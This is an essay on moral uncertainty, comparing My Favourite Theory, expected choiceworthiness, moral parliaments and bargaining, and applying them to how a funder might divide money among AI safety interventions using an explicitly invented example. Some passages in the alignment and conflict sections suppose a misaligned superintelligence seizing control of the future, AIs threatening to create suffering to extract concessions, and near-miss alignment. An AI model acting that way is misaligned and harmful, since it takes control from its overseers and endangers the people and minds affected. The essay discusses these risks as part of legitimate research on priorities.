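# Moral parliaments and bargaining models for choosing AI interventions under moral uncertainty

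## What is moral uncertainty, and why does it matter for choosing AI safety work?

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral view is correct, as opposed to not knowing the facts. Funders of AI safety work, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, often face it. Suppose a funder has a fixed sum to divide among three projects. One aims to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction, one to lower the chance that it leads to suffering on a vast scale, and one to protect people now alive from harms such as AI-assisted fraud. If everyone who could ever live matters equally, extinction is far worse than any harm confined to the present generation. If preventing extreme suffering comes first, humanity's survival is good only if the future holds little such suffering. If the funder has duties only to people who already exist, effects on the distant future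 don't count. She finds each view somewhat plausible, and she has to make the grants this year.

Theologians were already arguing about choices of this kind in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The Jansenist rule would not help the funder, since every way of dividing the money, including keeping it, has some chance of being wrong. Philosophers returned to the problem in the late twentieth century, and sustained discussion dates from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

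### Moral and empirical uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or wrong, whereas empirical uncertainty is about matters of fact. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the difference with someone who doesn't know what to wear because it might rain, and someone who doesn't know what to have for dinner because eating meat might be wrong. A weather forecast can help only with the first decision. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows everything the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

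The funder faces both empirical questions, about how likely AI is to cause extinction and whether a given project would lower that likelihood, and a moral question, about how bad extinction would be compared with a future full of suffering. These are easy to confuse because a person's answer to either kind can lead her not to fund work on preventing extinction. One person declines because she thinks the risk is tiny, another because she thinks she owes nothing to people who don't yet exist. New evidence about AI systems could change the first person's mind but not the second's.

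MacAskill and his co-authors doubt that the funder would be entitled to much confidence in one moral view, even if she thought harder about it, because ethics is difficult, equally reflective people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. They cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those experiments used questions with checkable answers, so extending the result to ethics is an inference. But it would be odd if people were better calibrated about ethics, where nobody can show them which of their answers were wrong.

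A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, here that a moral view is correct. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, all things considered. Some views only rank options, with no fact about how much better one is than another. On other views, the differences in choiceworthiness have sizes, so the difference between options A and B can be three times the difference between B and C. These sizes are defined only within a single view. Comparing a unit of value on one view with a unit on another is a separate problem, which philosophers call intertheoretic comparison, and it causes much of the difficulty in this field.

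### The "should" that depends on credences

In one sense, the funder should do whatever the correct moral view favours, regardless of what she believes. Philosophers call this the objective "should", and it doesn't help her when she is unsure which view is correct. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes two other senses. The "subjective should" takes account of a person's uncertainty about the facts, so a walker who packs a raincoat on a day that turns out dry may still have done as she should. The "super-subjective should" also takes account of a person's uncertainty about morality. Procedures for choosing under moral uncertainty are meant to identify what the funder should do in this last sense.

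Many philosophers believe that such a sense exists, and MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate why with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either leave Anne alive at half her healthy level of welfare or cure Charlotte completely. Giving each patient half the vial would leave both alive at slightly less than half their healthy levels. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she gives 50% credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 50% to the view that it counts as much as a human's. Adding up the patients' welfare gives the following choiceworthiness for each option.

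| Option | If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | If it counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All of the drug to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All of the drug to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is not the best option on either view, so Susan can be certain that it is objectively wrong. Yet it seems to be what a conscientious doctor would do, since either alternative risks a serious wrong to avoid a very slight one. Deciding to split also gives Susan no reason to change her credence in either view, which would be strange if "should" had only its objective sense. But the case for splitting depends heavily on the numbers. If half a vial left each patient at 20 instead of 49, splitting would score 20 or 40, and giving everything to Anne would be better on both views. A compromise is appealing when it is nearly as good as the best option on each view, and the example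 cannot show whether AI safety projects offer such compromises.

MacAskill and colleagues extend the example in a way that matters for anyone with time to think before giving. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection, and why. It seems obvious that she should buy it. Yet whichever view is correct, buying the letter and then acting rightly is $5 worse than acting rightly without it. We can explain why the letter is worth buying only if what Susan should do depends on her moral uncertainty.

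### Following the likeliest view

The funder could simply choose the moral view she thinks most likely to be correct and give the money as that view implies. This rule is called My Favourite Theory. Edward Gracely defended it in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014. It is easy to apply and requires no intertheoretic comparisons, because the person consults only one view. But the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out in *Metanormative Methods* that, oddly, a person who follows the rule acts the same way whether she is certain of a view or finds it only slightly more likely than its rivals.

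A deeper fault is that the result depends on how one counts views. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism (the family of views on which one should bring about the most welfare) and 10% in ethical egoism (the view that one should look after oneself). If she divides her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9%, and egoism, at 10%, becomes her favourite theory. Under the rule, she should then do something she is 90% sure is wrong, even when all ten versions agree on what she should do instead. The same can happen to the funder. She might think it most likely that preventing extinction matters most, then notice that she has several reasons for this: the happiness of future people, the survival of human culture, and the completion of projects that earlier generations began. If she counts these as separate views, the whole budget may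 go to a different project, even though her confidence that extinction work deserves it has not changed.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of one theory only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice in which they recommend different actions. This removes the arbitrariness, but almost any two versions disagree about some choice, so even slight variants usually count as separate theories. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Tracy, who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each, with the remaining 2% on utilitarianism. She must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. All 98 prioritarian versions favour the equal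 distribution, but My Favourite Theory requires the unequal one because utilitarianism is her single most probable theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gustafsson himself gave up My Favourite Theory in 2022 for another reason, because over a series of choices it can lead a person to a sequence of actions that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every view she takes seriously.

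The rule also takes no account of stakes. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example. Suppose a person has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than option B, and 49% in a theory on which A is enormously worse. My Favourite Theory recommends A. Few people would reason this way about a physical danger, where a 49% chance of catastrophe is a reason to give up a small benefit. It is hard to see why a 49% chance of doing something terrible should count for nothing.

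An obvious repair is to add up the credence behind each option instead of each theory, and choose the option most likely to be permissible. This rule, My Favourite Option, handles the ten utilitarian versions correctly, since their credences sum to 90% whenever they agree. But it still doesn't account for how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely prohibited. Given what she enjoys, the pie has a 40% chance of being permissible, the linguine 50% and the curry 30%, so the rule selects the linguine. But the only objection to the curry is that Kira would enjoy it a little less, while eating either of the other dishes may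 be gravely wrong.

A better procedure would have to take into account all of a person's credences and how much is at stake on each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the second requirement is in tension with avoiding intertheoretic comparisons, because saying that more is at stake on one view than on another looks very much like comparing the two. My Favourite Theory avoids this problem only because it ignores stakes.

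### Philosophers who reject the question

Some philosophers think the search for a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty is a mistake, because a person's uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what she should do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if moral credences determined what a person should do, someone certain of a false moral view would do as she should by acting on it, and would be blameless. But Harman claims that a false moral view is no excuse, so moral credences cannot have that role. She also compares two cases with the same structure. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure that he must beat his slaves and 10% sure that doing so is deeply wrong. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive and is 90% sure that he should, but some speeches have left him 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is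 a grave wrong. Moral caution would restrain Bernard, which seems right, but it would also have Bob break his promise, which does not. Harman explains that both men know the relevant facts, and what they should do follows from those facts and the true morality. Brian Weatherson objects that a person guided by the probability that an act is right makes a fetish of rightness, when she should care about people, promises and the like. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, calls the search for a theory "doomed to failure", partly because factual and moral ignorance differ. If a person has no way of finding out whether the pills in her hand are painkillers or rat poison, her ignorance excuses her. He holds that anyone can in principle discover moral truths, so ignorance of them is no excuse.

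The replies answer the objection about motive well, but the objection about blame less completely. MacAskill and his co-authors answer that a decent person can care about promises and suffering for their own sake and also care whether she is acting rightly. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, adds that the quality of someone's motive doesn't affect whether the claim about what she should do is true. On blame, MacAskill and his co-authors grant that certainty alone excuses nobody, but say Susan is excused because she did her best with all the evidence and arguments available. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives Harman a related reply, tying the relevant "should" to the credences a person ought to have rather than the ones she happens to have. That would help with Bob if the speeches gave him no good reason for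 his 10%. It helps less if some small credence is reasonable and the alleged wrong is enormous, so Harman's example keeps some force as a warning against letting improbable views with huge stakes decide everything. But the example doesn't give the funder an alternative, because if the sceptics are right, she should act on the true moral view, and she doesn't know which one that is.

### Four families of procedure

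Maximising expected choiceworthiness means scoring every option on every moral view, averaging the scores weighted by credence, and choosing the option with the highest average. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under worldview diversification, a funder divides the budget among sets of moral and empirical beliefs and lets each set guide its own share. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, philanthropists already allocate billions of dollars in much this way. Bargaining models treat the views as parties to a negotiation. The best known, the Nash bargaining solution, takes each party's gain over what it would get without a deal, raises that gain to the power of the credence in that view, and selects the agreement that maximises the product of the results.

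## Which AI interventions are good on some moral views and bad on others?

All four families of procedure start from how good or bad each option is on each moral view. Moral views often disagree about whether an AI intervention is good or bad, as well as about how good or bad it is. A sign-flipping option is better than doing nothing on one view and worse than doing nothing on another, so funding it may do harm.

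Upside-focused views give most weight to securing a very good future, usually one with a vast number of flourishing lives. Downside-focused views give most weight to preventing extreme suffering. Present-people (or "person-affecting") views count only what happens to people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do.

### What makes a view upside-focused or downside-focused

Lukas Gloor, who has written on ethics that prioritize preventing suffering, calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. The label therefore depends partly on facts. A classical utilitarian counts happiness and suffering equally, but Gloor expects her to be upside-focused in practice, because the happiness humanity could create far exceeds the suffering it could expect to prevent. If she learned that the future would almost certainly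 be miserable, the same values would make her downside-focused.

People can agree about what a future contains and disagree about whether it is worth having. Suppose, for example, that 99% of the beings in a future are very happy and 1% suffer greatly, and that one being's suffering counts w times as much as one being's happiness. The value of that future is proportional to 0.99 − 0.01w, which is positive if w is below 99 and negative if w is above 99. Gloor suggests, very roughly, that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the greatest possible happiness. He warns that nobody has proper units for measuring either, and presumably nobody has experienced either extreme.

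One objection to this classification is that it groups together people who agree on little. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for any suffering counts as downside-focused, but so does someone who would accept one unit of suffering for 200 units of happiness, and the two would want very different things for humanity. Gloor replies that most views lead to one of two sets of recommendations about which projects to choose for the long-term future. He has since conceded that some plausible views don't fit on the spectrum. For example, present-people views can give high priority to averting extinction without placing any value on creating happy people.

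### Lowering the risk of extinction

Upside-focused views give very high priority to reducing extinction risk, because extinction would prevent every good life that could have followed. Present-people views also favour this work, because whatever wiped out humanity would probably kill billions of people now alive, but they attach no value to the generations that would never be born. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to reduce extinction risk or improve the futures in which we survive, one participant with a present-people view says that extinction through falling birth rates would be no great moral catastrophe.

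Gloor thinks that downside-focused views have little reason to fund work on preventing extinction and may even count it as harmful. As far as anyone knows, suffering exists only on Earth. If humans or their machines spread through space, there could be enormously more of it, and extinction would make this spread much less likely. Humanity might instead relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, but space looks empty, and compassionate people would need to be firmly in control of the future. Gloor therefore concludes that downside-focused views have more to lose from space colonisation than to gain.

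Survival work changes the odds of space colonisation less if civilisation would recover from most catastrophes. Gloor estimates a roughly 80 to 90% chance that a nuclear war or pandemic that destroyed civilisation would only delay expansion into space, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make expansion some 10 to 20% more likely. But a rebuilt civilisation might have worse values or more hostile governments and still expand into space, so preventing the collapse also prevents some suffering. Gloor tentatively judges that the greater chance of expansion matters more, but says he feels less knowledgeable about extinction than about any other part of his analysis.

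He doesn't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. He thinks people with different values should cooperate, and that downside-focused donors should look for ways to prevent suffering without threatening what others care about. A participant in *Discussion Thread* who thinks the future will probably be bad gives a simpler reason not to increase the risk of extinction: it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people.

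Some people argue that even a little credence in upside-focused views is enough reason to prioritize human survival, because our descendants will be wiser and can decide whether to spread into space. Gloor answers that leaving the decision to them protects against terrible futures only where the risk is already lowest. Careful and compassionate people would avoid most terrible outcomes if they controlled the future, so the danger is mainly that things go wrong before such people are in control. He still gives the argument some weight, because our descendants will know more than we do, and he thinks it becomes important for someone with reasonably large credence in upside-focused views.

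All of this concerns extinction from causes other than AI. An AI that killed everyone might spread through space, so a downside-focused funder could not expect extinction by AI to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also delays any benefits to people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the harm from that delay on a moral view that counts only people now alive. Bostrom expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it went well. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year.

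Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People have an average of about 40 years left to live. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability of failure, so x can be as high as 97%. This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

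Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, because waiting can make the launch safer. His next model starts with a probability of failure p₀, which safety research reduces at a continuous rate r. The annual risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after a wait of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

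years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. If the initial risk is 5%, the model recommends launching immediately. If it is 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it is 50%, about nine years. Whenever the model recommends waiting at this rate of progress, it recommends launching once the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, people lose more expected years of life from ordinary deaths during another year's wait than they gain from a safer launch.

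An upside-focused funder would strongly object to a 19% chance of extinction that more waiting could reduce, because a few decades are trivial compared with a future that might last billions of years. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's future.

In the paper's other models, the best deployment date is later if each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, and earlier if the worst-off get priority, because old and sick people have less time to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. A pause of a few months or years at that point would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause now. So on views that focus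 on people alive today, a long general slowdown is bad, but a short pause just before deployment is often good.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But one can accept Bostrom's moral assumption and still doubt his conclusion. Bostrom acknowledges that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Such a breakthrough would greatly weaken the case against delay, but he gives no probability for it. Many people now alive also want humanity to continue after them, and counting only their own years of life leaves this out. Bostrom doesn't claim that the present-people view is the whole of morality, and in discussing the paper he suggested that it might be one caucus in a moral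 parliament.

Downside-focused views probably favour slowing down AI development. Gloor wants developers to proceed carefully and without an arms race, and he thinks buying time helps avoid both losing a good future and creating a terrible one. This is an argument for a cooperative slowdown, and it gives little support to one that drives the work into secret military programmes.

### Aligning AI to its users' wishes

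AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On upside-focused views, this is among the most important things anyone can do, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control of the future and make it nearly worthless. Present-people views favour it because it makes AI less likely to kill everyone now alive and more likely to cure their diseases. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. For example, a developer willing to take a 20% risk might launch as soon as better techniques lowered the risk to 20%, but would have waited without them.

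Gloor considers alignment probably good on downside-focused views, but with a wide range of possible results. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it. It might use conscious programs as workers, or simulate animal evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals could suffer. It would do so for even a slight benefit to its goals, whereas an AI with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid causing suffering.

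On downside-focused views, the danger is that alignment work might almost succeed. Gloor gives the example of an AI that is told to create as many happy minds as possible, but only partly understands the instruction and creates them in conditions that make some of them suffer. An AI might also faithfully serve cruel people, or ignore the suffering of kinds of minds its makers hadn't considered. Rival AIs might try to extract concessions from an AI that shared human values by threatening to do terrible things. Gloor expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good on these views if researchers give little attention to such dangers, and very good if they concentrate on avoiding them. For example, making AI systems easy to correct would give people more time to notice that the systems' goals are wrong.

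The strength of the near-miss objection depends on what would happen without the additional work. If AI systems would otherwise have goals unconnected to human values, improving them a little might take them from harmless indifference to a distorted version of what people want. But all developers want their systems to do roughly what they ask, even those who never think about extinction, so their ordinary efforts will probably produce goals at least vaguely related to human ones. In that case, further alignment research would mainly turn near misses into successes, although it would do nothing about developers with cruel aims.

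An AI that serves its users may neglect everyone else. Michael Dickens, who describes himself as an outsider to alignment research, assessed whether 12 categories of AI safety work are likely to benefit animals and digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers).

| Likely effect on non-humans | Categories of research |
|---|---|
| Good | Alignment theory; cooperation among many AI systems and people |
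| Somewhat good | Shaping the character and values of models |
| Little effect either way | Containing AI that may be misaligned; testing for dangerous abilities; designing AI that doesn't pursue its goals to extremes |
| Unclear | Studying the inner workings of models; using AI to supervise AI; making models' stated reasoning honest; filtering training data; designs that are safe by construction |
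| Bad | Adjusting models' behaviour through human feedback |

Dickens objects to human feedback because people rate answers by how much they like them. If a model raised animal welfare when someone asked for meal ideas, the user would probably be annoyed, and developers would train the model to stop. Methods for reading a model's thoughts could have the same result, because they would help developers find and remove a concern for animals. Dickens puts the chance that today's research agendas will together solve alignment at less than 5%, so he thinks his ranking probably doesn't matter much. The ranking also isn't exactly downside-focused, since someone who wants the future to be full of happy digital minds could use it too.

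### Giving AI wider moral concern

Some people want AI systems to care about animals and digital minds as well as their users. Dickens wants AI companies to include non-human welfare in the documents that describe how their models should behave. He thinks this would be relatively easy but very unlikely to influence a superintelligence directly. He has more hope for theoretical work that would give AI a general respect for the preferences of all beings, though he doubts researchers can finish it in time.

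People with downside-focused views have a clear reason to support such work, because most future suffering might occur in minds that nobody thought to protect. Gloor lists concern for non-human suffering among the things that may be good on both upside-focused and downside-focused views. But even someone who cares only about suffering could object that an AI that values conscious minds may create more of them, and some of those minds may suffer. If an AI cares about suffering, its enemies can also pressure it by threatening to cause suffering.

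On upside-focused views, the value of work to protect non-human minds depends on whose flourishing counts. If most future minds will be digital and their lives matter, treating them as we now treat farm animals would be disastrous, a possibility that worries one participant in *Discussion Thread*. If only human lives matter, such work has little benefit and may do harm. Dickens grants that moving effort towards work that is better for animals could be harmful if that work is less likely to solve alignment.

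The verdict for present-people views is an inference from what those views count. Someone who counts only humans would see little benefit in this work, and a small drawback whenever an AI put an animal's interests above its user's. Someone who also counts animals alive today could consider it very valuable.

### Reducing conflict

Companies or states may rush to build powerful AI before their rivals do, and AI systems with different goals may later threaten or fight one another. Gloor thinks such conflicts could cause extreme suffering, particularly if an AI threatened to create it to get its way. He therefore thinks research on how AI systems can bargain and cooperate could be very effective. Systems that avoid risks and are easily satisfied would also have less reason to fight.

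Upside-focused views favour reducing conflict because a race encourages developers to take risks with everyone's future, and a war could destroy that future. One participant in *Discussion Thread* thinks the risk of extinction for all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI, comes mainly from future wars. On present-people views, wars are bad because they kill people who exist. The participant who would not mind extinction through falling birth rates says that preventing all-out nuclear war is "great" on such a view. It is reasonable to extend this judgement to conflicts over AI that might lead to war, but not to every quarrel between AI companies.

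Cooperation would also make it easier to pause when a pause is most useful. Bostrom observes that if American and Chinese projects were level, neither would have much opportunity to pause alone, but they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and allow inspections. On present-people views, the agreement's value would change if it became a ban lasting decades. Reducing conflict is still the most plausible candidate here for an option that is at least modestly better than doing nothing on every view under consideration, though some people doubt that such options exist.

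### Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts

In the following table, "contested" means that the verdict is in dispute or could change if a disputed fact turned out differently.

| Kind of work | Upside-focused views | Downside-focused views | Present-people views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering extinction risk from causes other than AI | Very good | Unpromising, possibly bad (contested) | Good |
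| Slowing AI development | Good if it lowers the risk (contested) | Probably good (contested) | Bad if long, often good if short and late (contested) |
| Aligning AI to its users' wishes | Very good | Probably good, with a risk of terrible near misses (contested) | Good (contested) |
| Giving AI wider moral concern | Good if non-human lives count (contested) | Good (contested) | Little effect, or good if living animals count (contested) |
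| Reducing conflict | Good | Very good | Good |

To find out whether an intervention is good on one view and bad on another because of values or facts, we can hold one fixed and change the other. For example, two funders might both expect 99% of future beings to be happy and 1% to suffer. If one gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness and the other gives it a thousand times the weight, the first will think humanity's survival is good and the second will think it is bad. More evidence about the future would not settle this disagreement, because it comes from their values.

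People can also disagree about whether survival is good for purely factual reasons. One participant in *Discussion Thread* believes that the future will be bad on average if things continue as they are, so reducing extinction risk makes a bad outcome more likely. Someone could believe this while giving happiness and suffering equal weight. Gloor is more optimistic, at least about the extremes, because people would deliberately try to create very good futures, whereas very bad ones would require things to go wrong in specific ways. Evidence about how people use power over animals, or whether governments can cooperate, is relevant to this disagreement.

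Most of the disagreement about pausing AI is factual too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might happen too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less cooperative countries or to the military. If computers and algorithms continued to improve during the pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. Enforcing the pause might also require a dangerous concentration of power. People with identical values can disagree about how likely these outcomes are, and each one gives both upside-focused and downside-focused funders a reason to worry.

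Sometimes values determine whether a result counts as a failure. If a temporary pause became a permanent ban on superintelligence, an upside-focused funder would lose most of what she hoped for, and a present-people funder would lose the cures. A downside-focused funder might be relieved, as long as the ban didn't create a tyranny. People who agree on the probability of a near miss in alignment may likewise disagree about whether a wonderful future is worth that risk.

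A funder can account for factual uncertainty by calculating each project's expected value on each moral view. For a pause, she would estimate how likely it is to succeed and to backfire, then average the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This gives her one number for each project on each view. If a project's number is positive on some views and negative on others, those views differ on whether the project is good overall.

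### An invented example

Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.6 in an upside-focused moral view and 0.4 in a downside-focused one. The table shows the value of spending her whole budget on each option, compared with doing nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Upside-focused view (0.6) | Downside-focused view (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival work | +10 | −5 |
| Suffering-prevention work | 0 | +5 |
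| Broadly accepted work | +4 | +3 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Of the three options, survival work is the one that is good on some moral views and bad on others. It might mean preventing engineered pandemics. Suffering-prevention work might mean research on avoiding the worst near misses in alignment, and broadly accepted work could be an effort to reduce conflict between AI developers.

The budget is divisible and returns are linear, so spending half the budget on a project achieves exactly half as much. If the funder spends a share s on survival work, p on suffering prevention and b on broadly accepted work, with the shares adding up to at most 1, the results are worth 10s + 4b on the upside-focused view and −5s + 5p + 3b on the downside-focused view. An equal split between survival work and suffering prevention, for instance, is worth 5 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused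 view. To match the broadly accepted option's 4 on the upside-focused view using only those two projects, she would have to put 40% into survival work and 60% into suffering prevention. That split is worth only 1 on the downside-focused view, compared with 3 for the broadly accepted work, so in this example no mixture of the other two projects does as well as the broadly accepted option on both views.

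The two columns don't necessarily use the same unit, so adding them requires assuming an intertheoretic comparison. Changing one column's unit could change the recommendation from any procedure that adds them.

The example includes only two views, so it omits the present-people view and its objection to long delays. It also gives the same numbers to everyone within a group of views, even if one person weights suffering at 200 to one and another thinks nothing can outweigh it. The example leaves out absolute prohibitions too. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to deceive the public could not express this as −5.

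Real funders can't be as sure of the numbers. Each entry is an average over factual possibilities, so a project that always achieves +4 looks the same as one that achieves +20 half the time and −12 the other half. The credences are just as uncertain, and a funder who says 0.6 might say 0.5 next week.

Linear returns are most realistic for a small donor in a large field. A large funder would probably pay for the best projects first and achieve less with each additional grant, so she has reason to spread her money even if she is certain of one moral view. Divisibility fails for projects that achieve nothing below a minimum size, and for a researcher who has only one career.

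In reality, projects also affect one another. Preventing suffering in the distant future matters only if there is a distant future, so successful survival work makes suffering prevention more valuable. Other funders may give less to a project once she supports it, or oppose a project she funds if they consider it harmful. In the example she must spend the money now or not at all, but a real funder could keep some until she had learned more about AI or changed her mind about ethics.

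## What does maximising expected choiceworthiness recommend?

Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the funder chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted average score. If her credences in n views are p₁ to pₙ, and those views give option A the values c₁(A) to cₙ(A), then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A).

For the invented example, the formula gives the scores below. Suppose for now that a point is worth the same in both columns.

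| Option | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival work | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × −5 = −2 | 4 |
| Broadly accepted work | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Suffering-prevention work | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Survival work, which has positive value on one view and negative value on the other, has the highest score. Because returns are linear, moving any money to another project would lower the total, so MEC gives the whole budget to survival work. The option that both views accept gets no money, although it scores only a tenth less.

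### The argument from analogy

The standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty tells people to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way. How a person should make decisions doesn't depend on whether she is unsure about biology or another subject, about truths that could have been otherwise or truths that could not, or about things we learn from experience or things we work out by reasoning. It would be arbitrary to treat uncertainty about moral claims differently from uncertainty about non-moral ones.

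One objection to assigning probabilities to moral theories is that moral truths are necessary. There is a chance of rain tomorrow, but utilitarianism is either true or false and could not have been otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. They admit that standard probability theory cannot represent this person's doubt, because it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. But people do have such doubts and have to act on them.

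They also describe Sophie, who can't tell which kind of uncertainty she has. She is sure that she shouldn't eat chickens if they are persons in the moral sense, but she doesn't know whether they are. Her doubt might be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. Funders are often in her position. A funder who doubts that harm to a digital mind matters may be unsure what the mind feels, what sort of feeling counts, or both.

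Harman and Hedden reject the analogy because they think moral ignorance doesn't change what a person should do. Weatherson argues that if moral uncertainty matters, then uncertainty about what is good for oneself should matter too, and he thinks it doesn't. In his example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He wouldn't enjoy the art, and he thinks it unlikely that seeing beautiful things is good for him in itself. He would lose nothing by stopping and might benefit, yet he seems to make no mistake by walking past. MacAskill and colleagues answer that he would lose time he could spend on something he enjoys. They add that if he had two equally long and tiring routes home, and one went past great architecture, he should take that one. Their answer is convincing, although a case with so little at stake is weak evidence for either side.

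Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't show that the funder should take a probability-weighted average. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that the same rule should govern both kinds of uncertainty, and they are open to a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Under Lara Buchak's theory, a leading one of this kind, an option with two possible outcomes is worth the value of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by a function of the improvement's probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 50% chance of 10 points and a 50% chance of nothing would be worth 2.5 instead of 5. If the funder did this with her two moral views, survival work would be worth −5 + 0.6² × 15 = 0.4, suffering-prevention work 0.4² × 5 = 0.8, and broadly accepted work 3 + 0.6² × 1 = 3.36, by far the highest of the three. So the recommendation to put everything into survival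 work depends on risk neutrality, which the analogy alone cannot justify.

The insurance analogy is weakest where MEC has to add together values from the funder's two moral views, because each view has its own scale. A homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance uses the same values to judge a fire and an ordinary year.

### Harm on one view

MEC gives no special weight to negative scores. We can see this by adding 5 to every score on the downside-focused view, including the score for doing nothing. Survival work now scores 0 on that view, broadly accepted work 8, suffering-prevention work 10 and doing nothing 5. Every option's expected choiceworthiness rises by 2, so the ranking stays the same, even though no option now has a negative score.

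For MEC, only differences in choiceworthiness between options matter. Survival work is 6 points better than broadly accepted work on the upside-focused view and 8 points worse on the downside-focused view. Weighted by credence, the advantage is 3.6 points and the disadvantage 3.2, so MEC recommends survival work by a margin of 0.4. Of the 8 points, 3 come from good that the funder fails to do and 5 from harm that she causes, but MEC gives every point the same weight.

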